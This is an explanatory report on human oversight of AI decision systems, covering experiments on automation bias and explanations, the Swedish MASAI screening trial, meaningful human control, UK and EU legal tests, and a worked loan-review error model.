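| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Compared with the better of people or AI | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35, from 171 effect sizes |
| Explanations | No significant effect | Larger gains over people alone |

Few of the newer experiments measured the AI on its own, so the −0.35 rests on a small part of the evidence. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage by hand. Because the system accepts only peer-reviewed papers, many of the experiments probably tested models much weaker than today's strongest ones. Stronger models may not help with this problem, because in the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI did worst where the AI alone was better than the people.

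### A heart-sound classifier that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system that people have learned to trust begins to fail, which an average over many experiments doesn't show. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were doctors still in specialist training.

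Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but not that they had edited its advice. The edited advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, which gave participants another chance to realise that something was wrong.

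Participants classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly, fewer than if they had always followed the system. That fell to 58% for the last ten. The system was wrong on all of those ten and there were only two possible answers, so participants agreed with a wrong answer 42% of the time. They would have made some of these mistakes without its advice, but not all. In each of the last three sets of recordings, participants did better than the failing system and worse than people who had not yet seen its advice.

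Half of the participants had to make their own judgement before they saw the advice, and could then change it. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*, because it forces people to think about the case for themselves. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but on the last ten recordings this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for participants who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, a gap like this in a single set of recordings could be chance. The gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, and the trial provides no evidence that it helps.

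In the group that judged first, people's unaided judgements stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, but their confidence in them fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the system. Many apparently took the growing disagreement as a sign that they were making mistakes themselves, which is reasonable for someone who has just learned that the system is 96% accurate. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards, without prompting, that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it becoming less reliable.

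Real failures are usually less extreme than a classifier that gets everything wrong, and doctors normally know more about a patient than age, sex and one heart sound. The system also deteriorated in the same order for everyone, and its worst advice came with the mismatched pictures, so nobody can separate the effect of the advice from that of the pictures. Still, a hospital or lender shouldn't count on its reviewers to alert it when a system fails. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers also monitor a system's results across many patients, where a change is easier to see than in one person's cases.

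### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored every mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up roughly a tenth of the total.

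Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Sánchez adds that detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women while reading workload fell by 44%.

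Finding more cancers does not help women if the extra cancers would never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but the difference was too small to show that it was better. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

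MASAI and the heart-sound experiment tested different things. The Swedish software worked properly throughout, so the trial provides little evidence about whether radiologists would have noticed a failure. But the trial's design avoided several problems that affect reviewers elsewhere.

Above all, the software helped determine where radiologists spent their time, instead of giving a single doctor a verdict to accept or reject. Vaccaro and colleagues recommended dividing tasks in this way in 2024, but only three of the 106 experiments they reviewed had tested a division fixed in advance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, although that finding is exploratory.

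Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the radiologists also looked at each mammogram before they saw the software's marks for suspicious areas. They already knew the risk score, so they were not entirely free from anchoring. The software showed marks only for the riskiest 30% or so of mammograms, to limit distraction and false alarms. A mark also points to a particular place in the image, which the radiologist can then examine.

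The radiologists' expertise and the chance to consult colleagues probably helped too. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. When they were unsure about a case, they could refer it to a meeting where two radiologists decided together, whereas nobody in the heart-sound experiment could ask a colleague.

Under the Swedish arrangement, if the software misses a cancer and gives the mammogram a low score, only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist has seen the reassuring score. The interval cancer results suggest that the arrangement did not increase the number of missed cancers overall while the software worked well. If the software got worse, it would give more mammograms with cancer a low score, and only one radiologist would read each of them.

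MASAI doesn't contradict the meta-analyses either. It compared radiologists with AI to radiologists without it, and people with AI usually do better than people alone. The trial had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did compare AI alone with radiologists, and AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that it was on a par with two of them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI in that study acted as an independent third reader. The radiologists could not see its results, so they could not anchor on them, at least until the joint meeting. The AI could send a case to that meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it.

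### Explanations make people agree

Developers hoped explanations would help people recognise bad advice, because a reviewer who saw reasons that made no sense would look more closely. Early experiments seemed to support this, since people given explanations did better than people working alone. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more often, even blindly, would have improved their results.

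They therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews highlighted the words or passages that supported the answer. Each version of each task had about 100 participants. They learned after every answer whether they had been right, and earned more for better results.

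On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's confidence, and 88% when they saw an explanation as well. Explanations did not significantly improve combined accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

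Better explanations did not solve the problem. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a plausible argument for each answer, including the wrong ones, and participants found some of these arguments convincing. A loan officer could have the same trouble with a language model, which can write a fluent paragraph for either decision. The researchers also tried showing the argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

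The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make them wary.

More recent work has found the same tendency. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not these two assessments agreed.

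Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but participants followed the advice more often when they could see the agreement. Disagreement should have prompted them to look more closely, but it did not change their decisions. In most real systems, agreement between two sources probably is some evidence that the advice is right, so following it would be sensible. In the loan example, agreement would be misleading if two models recommended refusal because they had used the same faulty credit record.

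Written explanations also made participants follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but their decisions became slightly more accurate. This is to be expected if the advice is usually right. Suppose people can't tell good advice from bad, the advice is right 75% of the time, and there are two possible answers. If explanations persuade them to accept 20 pieces of advice they would otherwise have rejected, about 15 of their answers change from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. They gain ten correct answers without getting better at spotting mistakes.

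The same effect could account for the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that explanations are associated with larger gains over people alone. That finding comes from comparing different experiments, so another difference between them may be responsible. Even if explanations do cause the gains, a lender can't conclude that they make its officers better reviewers. They may just persuade officers to follow a good model, which helps only while the model stays good.

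### Making people think first

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into two kinds. Some give people information about the system, such as explanations or a confidence score, and others get people to consider the evidence for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos combined the two by adding cognitive forcing to explanations.

In one experiment, 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. It correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of the photographs. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

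| | Picked the right ingredient to remove, all photographs | Picked it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately removed the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time. Forcing reduced this substantially, to 48%, but people without any AI still did far better on the photographs the AI got wrong. Over all the photographs, forcing made no significant difference. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than a simple delay.

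People also tended to like and trust the versions that worked less well, so a lender that asks its officers which screen they prefer could easily end up with the one that makes them least careful. Participants who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from forcing, which suggests that it may be least helpful to the reviewers who need it most.

One likely reason forcing helped with meals but not with heart sounds is that the AI's mistakes were easier to see in the photographs, though the experiments differed in many other ways. Someone who has already noticed the rice on a plate can tell that the AI has missed it. A medical student who thinks they heard a murmur has no visible evidence of it, and may conclude that the AI is more accurate. People who judge first may therefore still need evidence to stick with their own opinion when the AI disagrees.

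### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice. Checking takes effort, and people decide, not always consciously, whether it is worth it. In a simplified version of this argument, a person will check the output if

p × b > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, b is what finding a mistake is worth to the person, and c is the effort of checking.

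Suppose catching a wrong refusal is worth ten minutes' effort to the loan officer, and one refusal in ten is wrong. A check is then worth one minute on average. The officer won't spend 20 minutes reassessing the file, but will spend 30 seconds looking up a payment if the explanation shows where to find it. If only one refusal in 200 is wrong, a check is worth three seconds, so even the 30-second lookup no longer seems worthwhile. This is another way to understand why people stop paying attention to a reliable system.

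In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so explanations gave people no extra reason to check the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether this changed with harder tasks by asking 731 participants to find the exit of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations did not reduce overreliance in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones, where following a suggested path to check it was much less work than searching for one. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance further, and so did paying people more for correct answers.

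*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Some solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a path through a maze. Even then, checking may work in only one direction. A valid path proves that the maze has a way out, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there isn't one.

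Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 cases, the explanation did not allow people to verify the answer. In 21 of these, people and AI together did no better than the stronger of the two alone. In the other three, they did better, but they also did so without explanations. In all five cases where the explanation did allow verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. But Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, and five cases are not many. One of the failures involved lending decisions with explanations of how much each factor mattered, the kind that SHAP and LIME produce.

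Fok and Weld call the faithfulness of an explanation largely irrelevant to the quality of these decisions. This is plausible, but only when the reviewer can check the answer itself. In a maze, for example, if the path leads to the exit, it doesn't matter whether the AI found the exit that way. An applicant who wants to know why the lender refused the loan still needs a faithful explanation, and so does a developer looking for a fault.

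### What the loan officer would need

For the application with 360 points, the lender could add any of these explanations to the word "refuse" on the officer's screen.

| Explanation | What the officer could quickly check |
|---|---|
| "Missed payments: −60. Score 40 points below the cut-off." | The arithmetic |
| "The applicant's history suggests difficulty in meeting obligations." | Almost nothing |
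| "One missed payment, due on 3 March, according to the credit bureau. The applicant's bank statement for March is on page 4." | Whether the payment left the account on time |

All three could accompany the same refusal, but only the last makes it easy to discover that the refusal is based on a mistake, because it points to evidence from outside the model. If the officer's only source were the bureau's record, checking the explanation would just make the error look correct.

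The officer must also be able to recognise a mistake. Mishra and colleagues cite research on medical images in which more detailed output helped less experienced people most, so an explanation can make up for some lack of expertise. But in the hotel-review and heart-sound experiments, people had trouble telling whether an answer was right even when they had the whole case in front of them. An explanation won't help them do this if it refers to something they can't judge.

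Some explanations contain clues to their own mistakes. Mishra and colleagues mention an experiment in which contradictions within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers specifically, which is much more useful than making them suspicious of every answer. In their own study, participants ignored the disagreement between photographs and specifications, perhaps because nobody had told them what it meant. Mishra and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, showing such details only when they conflict and explaining the conflict.

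Even a good explanation won't help an officer who has no time to open page 4 or nothing to gain from finding a mistake. The maze experiments suggest that people would check more if they were better rewarded for accuracy, though a few cents in an online experiment are a poor guide to what motivates an employee.

No explanation can make every part of the decision checkable. The officer can find out today whether a payment was late, but not whether the applicant would repay a loan over the next five years. If the facts in the file are correct but the officer disagrees with the prediction, an explanation of the score can't show whether the prediction is right. The officer then has to rely on judgement, and the experiments suggest that human judgement improves on the model mainly where people are better at the task than the model is.

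## What makes human involvement meaningful?

Suppose an officer at the lender confirms 300 of the scoring system's decisions a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the officer has an average of 96 seconds for each one, yet the lender can truthfully claim to have a human in the loop.

Philosophers and lawmakers have tried to rule out arrangements like this by requiring control or involvement to be "meaningful" or "effective". They agree that a person's presence is not enough, but disagree about whether somebody has to consider each decision or whether it can be enough that the people who set up the process understood it and are accountable for it.

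### Control over weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics feared that such weapons could not tell civilians from combatants, and that nobody could be held responsible after a war crime. Some also thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies. Many governments and scholars liked the phrase because it concerns the quality of the control and not just a person's position in the loop. But nobody had worked out in detail what it meant, so engineers couldn't design for it.

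In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. According to the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, a person is responsible only if whatever produces their decisions responds to reasons and they have accepted it as their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from going out to help a stranger fails the first condition, because they can see the reason to help but can't act on it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets the second, because they chose to rely on chance, and so they are still responsible for the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of what produces the decision, so the two requirements become conditions on people and machines together, which they call tracking and tracing.

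*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts those reasons depend on. A system that tracks these reasons gets the present case right and would also have got it right if the facts had been different, a requirement borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Its results were good because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

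For missed payments, tracking would require the following:

- If the applicant had missed a payment, the process would count it against them.
- If the applicant had not missed a payment, the process would not count one against them.

The second condition fails if the bank lost the payment and the credit bureau recorded it as missed, because the process then tracks the bureau's file rather than the applicant's behaviour. An officer could correct this by opening the bank statement, but probably won't with 96 seconds per file. The process should also respond if the reasons change. If the lender decides that a payment missed during a hospital stay shouldn't count, the formula can't apply that decision, because it has no input for why a payment was missed.

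*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be present when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink beforehand.

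Responsibility can get lost when some people understand a system's limits and others feel responsible for its decisions. Suppose the formula's developers know it works badly for self-employed people, but assume the loan officers will catch those cases. The officers know they answer for refusals, but believe the formula works for everybody. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the process fails the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

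Neither condition requires the officer who confirms 300 decisions. The system may track the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers, and the person who understands it and answers for it may be the head of lending. The lender could also limit the formula to cases it handles well, for example by sending self-employed applicants and disputed credit records to a person, much as separate lanes could keep driverless cars away from cyclists. The process could then be under meaningful human control without an officer, and having one click to confirm each decision would not guarantee that control.

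In the debate over autonomous weapons, the philosopher Peter Asaro and others insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be exercised from a distance, but doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough. Control from a distance is easier to accept for loans, because a lender can reverse a refusal. But nobody looks at the individual case, so a mistake that the designers didn't foresee will go unnoticed unless the applicant complains.

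Meeting the two conditions doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is still in control, and so is a lender that deliberately penalises people from poor districts. Somebody also has to decide whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to clear up an ambiguity in the framework and make it easier for designers to apply.

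### Four conditions for a reviewer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the reviewer rather than the whole system. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risks, and identify four things a person needs in order to do that.

- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't provide this, and neither does a right to object if the organisation ignores objections by default.
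- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide what to do and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention. Watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use them to reject people of colour.

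The officer who makes 300 decisions a day has causal power if their approval leads to a loan. The time limit weakens that power, however, because 96 seconds may be enough to overturn a refusal but not to ask the applicant for a document. The officer's epistemic access is worse, because they can see the score and the three inputs but would have to look elsewhere to find out that one input is wrong. Their self-control is doubtful for most of the day, given Bainbridge's point about how hard it is to keep watching for rare events.

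Intentions depend partly on how the lender treats the officer. A bonus for clearing files quickly gives the officer a reason to agree with the system. Sterz and colleagues note that people may let a wrong output stand if they have to file a report whenever they override one. They also warn about conflicting roles, as when a manager must both hire only the best candidates and correct unfair scores. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper that extends the four conditions, accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work could encourage good ones.

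The first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An officer who has no time to find out what is wrong with a file can't protect the applicant, but isn't morally responsible for a wrong refusal either. The lender therefore can't fairly blame the officer when one comes to light.

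People's sense of responsibility also seems to depend on having a meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that ended in a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The finding is about how participants felt, so it doesn't settle who was responsible.

All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given context. The lender might argue that 96 seconds is enough for an applicant with 600 points and a spotless record, and it might be right. The argument is much weaker for a refusal that depends on a single disputed payment.

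An officer who met all four conditions for every file would usually satisfy the tracing condition too, since that officer would understand the process and accept responsibility for it. But a head of lending who has never seen the applicant's file, and so doesn't meet the four conditions, can also satisfy the tracing condition.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so lenders and employers have a reason to show that a person did more than rubber-stamp the result.

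If the lender buys its score from a credit agency and the officer confirms almost every refusal below 400 points, the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment implies that the agency may have made the decision under the GDPR. That case involved a score that one company passed to another. If the lender calculates the score itself, the main question is still how much the officer contributes.

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Under the regulator's test, set out in ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's output without meaningfully considering whether it was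 appropriate does not meet this test.

The ICO applied this test to employers that score job applicants automatically. Most employers thought the tools only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The evidence showed that in practice the tools were making decisions on their own. Managers concentrated on the highest-scoring candidates and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of those lower down.

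In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every application, but reads only the green ones and some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager issued them. A process can therefore lack meaningful human involvement for the rejected candidates, who need it most, while providing it for successful ones.

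If the loan officer spends eight minutes on each of the 40 applications closest to the cut-off, that takes five hours and 20 minutes and leaves about 37 seconds for each of the other 260. The lender could show an auditor 40 carefully reviewed files, but under the ICO's approach those reviews would not help the applicant with 360 points if that application was among the 260. An average time per case would also hide the difference between the two groups.

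The ICO also rejects the argument that designing the model or choosing its weights counts as human involvement. Designers finish their work long before the organisation decides about a particular person, so they can't change that decision directly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, by contrast, allow designers to provide the control. The two positions concern different questions, because a well-designed process may be under human control in general while an applicant still needs somebody who can deal with a mistake in one file.

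A solely automated decision can be lawful in Britain. The Information Commissioner's Office says employers can either involve a person meaningfully in every candidate's case or apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. These include telling people about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. A lender with one officer for 300 files may do better to acknowledge that its decisions are automated and fund a proper appeal than to have the officer review every file.

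Some details of the British rules may change. The ICO published its updated guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a consultation draft in March 2026, and also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Lenders should check which version is current. The requirement of meaningful involvement is in the legislation, so it doesn't depend on the guidance.

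### What the AI Act requires of reviewers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, under rules that will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. Article 14 will require providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 26 will require deployers to give reviewers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

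Sterz and colleagues compared these duties with their own four conditions, using the text the European Parliament approved in 2024. The ICO's test can be included in the same comparison.

| What the reviewer needs | ICO's test | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Real influence before the decision takes effect; authority and discretion to change it | Ability to disregard, override or reverse an output, or to stop the system; authority from the deployer |
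| Epistemic access | Competence; meaningful consideration of whether the output is appropriate | Understanding of the system's capacities and limits; ability to interpret its output; training |
| Self-control | No separate requirement | Awareness of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | No separate requirement | No direct equivalent |

The AI Act's list is more detailed than the ICO's test, but its items vary more in precision. For example, a stop button is specific, but a proper understanding of the system's limits is open to many interpretations. The measures also apply only as far as they are "appropriate and proportionate", so each provider has to work out which ones its system needs. A technical standard on oversight, still in draft, should eventually help. Courts will still have to decide whether the oversight in a particular case was effective, and Sterz and colleagues argue that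 they need a definition of effective oversight to do so.

Automation bias is the only psychological problem on the list, although tiredness and lack of motivation can do as much damage. Awareness of the bias may not help much, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had training in AI and its mistakes still misled them. For the loan, it matters more that Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input, as Sterz and colleagues point out. An officer could understand exactly what a score of 360 means and still confirm a refusal based on somebody else's missed payment.

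The 2021 draft of Article 14 requires two people to check biometric matches, such as a match between a face and a police photograph. The second person adds protection if both examine the images independently. If both see the system's answer first and have only a few seconds, they may well make the same mistake.

As Kowalski reported, adding a reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class under the Commission's draft guidelines. This is because the Act's classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, advertising and technical documents (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, general part, 2026). A provider can't avoid this classification by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing encourages them. The guidelines are not binding even once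 adopted, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The GDPR and the AI Act therefore give the lender different incentives. If an officer really decides, the loan falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the lender keeps all its duties under the AI Act. If the officer only clicks through the system's recommendation, the lender remains subject to Article 22 and, from December 2027, probably also breaches its AI Act duty to provide effective oversight.

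### Adding a person to avoid the rules

A rule that applies only when no human is involved gives organisations an incentive to involve one as little as possible. A researcher giving evidence to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) described "quasi-automation", in which a person looks at the output for three to five seconds and approves it so that the organisation can say a human decided and avoid legal duties. The ICO found that most of the employers believed their managers were making the decisions, which shows that this can also happen without any plan to evade the law.

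Ben Green, the best-known critic of such rules, examined 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. According to the summary of his 2022 study in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the policies often rely on people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably. The policies may also give false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems. False reassurance may be worse than a useless check, because a public body could use the promise of human review to justify a system it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

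Green wants institutions to take more responsibility for oversight, and wants evidence that people can oversee a system before a policy relies on them to do so. Under most of the legal tests above, the lender has to show that its officer has the authority and competence to change a refusal. Green would also want evidence that officers in that position actually catch wrong refusals. If there were none, the lender would have to justify the system without counting on the officer.

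The experiments on human review support this demand, since people often accept wrong advice even when they are free to reject it. The demand is strongest where the officer's purpose is to correct errors. An officer whose purpose is to listen to the applicant and explain the decision may be worth having even if they catch few mistakes, but the lender should then not present that officer as a safeguard against mistakes.

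Sterz and colleagues agree that results so far are mixed. But they warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has defined when it is effective, and cite cases in which people identified a system's errors. Their four conditions could help explain why some officers catch mistakes and others don't. The conditions can't replace Green's evidence, though, because a lender may sincerely believe its officers meet all four.

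Researchers are also looking for ways to involve people only where they help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, decisions were more accurate when people could choose only from this set. A loan decision has two possible answers, so narrowing the options wouldn't help the officer. The method could still pick out the applications for which both "approve" and "refuse" remain plausible, leaving the officer far fewer than 300 a day to review. But the officer wouldn't see an application if a false credit record made "refuse" the only answer in the set.

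Crootof and colleagues would regulate people and machines as a single system, drawing on the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Their rules would cover the technology's design, its users and the organisation around them. Crick reports a similar argument by Johann Laux, that an institution's incentives and capacity determine whether oversight has any substance. An inspector at the lender would therefore look at who set the target of 300 as well as at the officer who tries to meet it.

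### A parliamentary committee's answer

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, proposed making the legal requirement stricter. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry of more than a year. Evidence to the inquiry included accounts of AI systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, the report makes 20 recommendations to the government, including a dedicated AI law and prior approval for systems with a high risk of harming human rights.

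UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out the committee's position that the mere presence of a human in the loop doesn't amount to meaningful involvement in automated decisions. The committee wants clearer law and stronger rules in the UK GDPR. Crick explains that the committee expects a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

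Independence is a demanding requirement. On one reading, an officer who sees the score, considers it and has the power to change the result meets the ICO's test. But if the officer always sees "refuse" before opening the file, anchoring makes it doubtful that their view is independent. The lender might have to let officers judge the file before they see the score, although the heart-sound experiment found no benefit from judging first.

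Crick, chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission to act on their judgement and the practical power to do so in the time available. This addresses the loan officer's problem more directly than independence does, because an officer could independently conclude that a credit record looks wrong and still have no time to phone the bureau before the next file arrives.

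Crick also wants the person affected to have notice, reasons and an effective way to challenge the decision. These safeguards can work even when the reviewer fails. The committee wants companies that create AI systems to bear more of the responsibility for preventing harm, and complains that they have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. If the supplier of the loan formula knew that it treated self-employed people badly, the lender's officer should not be their only protection.

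The government had until 14 November 2026 to respond. It missed that deadline, according to *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (Open Rights Group, 2026), which campaign groups and researchers sent to the prime minister. The signatories want an AI law that places duties on organisations throughout a system's life, with an independent regulator to enforce them. In a September letter to a different parliamentary committee, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), had written only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". For now, a British lender must meet the requirement in Article 22A, but the committee's stricter standard of independence is still only a recommendation.

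## How should a human review step be designed and tested?

Reviewers with time, authority and good intentions can still make a system's decisions worse. Whether review helps depends on how the organisation sets it up, what share of wrong decisions reviewers catch, and what share of correct decisions they overturn. The organisation can measure both rates.

Suppose the invented lender has grown and now makes 1,000 decisions a day, with four loan officers employed to review them. In this example, a decision is wrong if the lender would have decided differently with the correct facts, such as when the missed payment belonged to somebody else. This definition doesn't cover whether the borrower will repay, which nobody can check on the day of the decision.

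### What is the reviewer for?

Who should do the review depends on its purpose. Dinstein and Kim, in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, point out that an organisation concerned with accuracy needs someone who knows the subject, while one concerned with transparency needs someone who understands the AI system. At the lender, an officer who looks for mistakes in credit records needs access to the credit bureau and the bank statements, and an officer who explains refusals needs to be patient on the phone.

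Sometimes it is best to have no reviewer. Dinstein and Kim give the example of software that removes noise from photographs by fixed, objective criteria, where constant human intervention would probably cause more errors. Review by loan officers can also increase errors when its purpose is to correct mistakes.

### How reviewers add errors

If the system gets 5% of its 1,000 daily decisions wrong, 50 applicants get the wrong answer. Suppose the officers catch 40% of these errors, which removes 20. They also overturn 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 28.5 errors a day on average. The review therefore raises the lender's wrong decisions from 50 to 58.5 a day.

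Let e be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the officers catch, and f the share of correct decisions they overturn. For each decision they review, the officers remove d × e errors on average and add f × (1 − e). They break even when the two are equal, which gives

f = d × e / (1 − e)

For this lender the limit is 0.4 × 0.05 / 0.95, or 2.1%, and the officers exceed it at 3%. If the system improved until only 1% of its decisions were wrong, the limit would fall to 0.4%, or about one correct decision overturned in every 250. Solving the same equation for e shows that review reduces errors only when more than f / (f + d) of the system's decisions are wrong. For these officers that is 3/43, or 7%.

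The formula gives all errors equal weight. Suppose the officers review only refusals, 5% of which are wrong, and the lender considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful approval. The limit then doubles to 4.2%, so overturning 3% of correct refusals becomes acceptable. The lender should choose the weighting before it sees the officers' results, because afterwards it could pick one that makes them look good.

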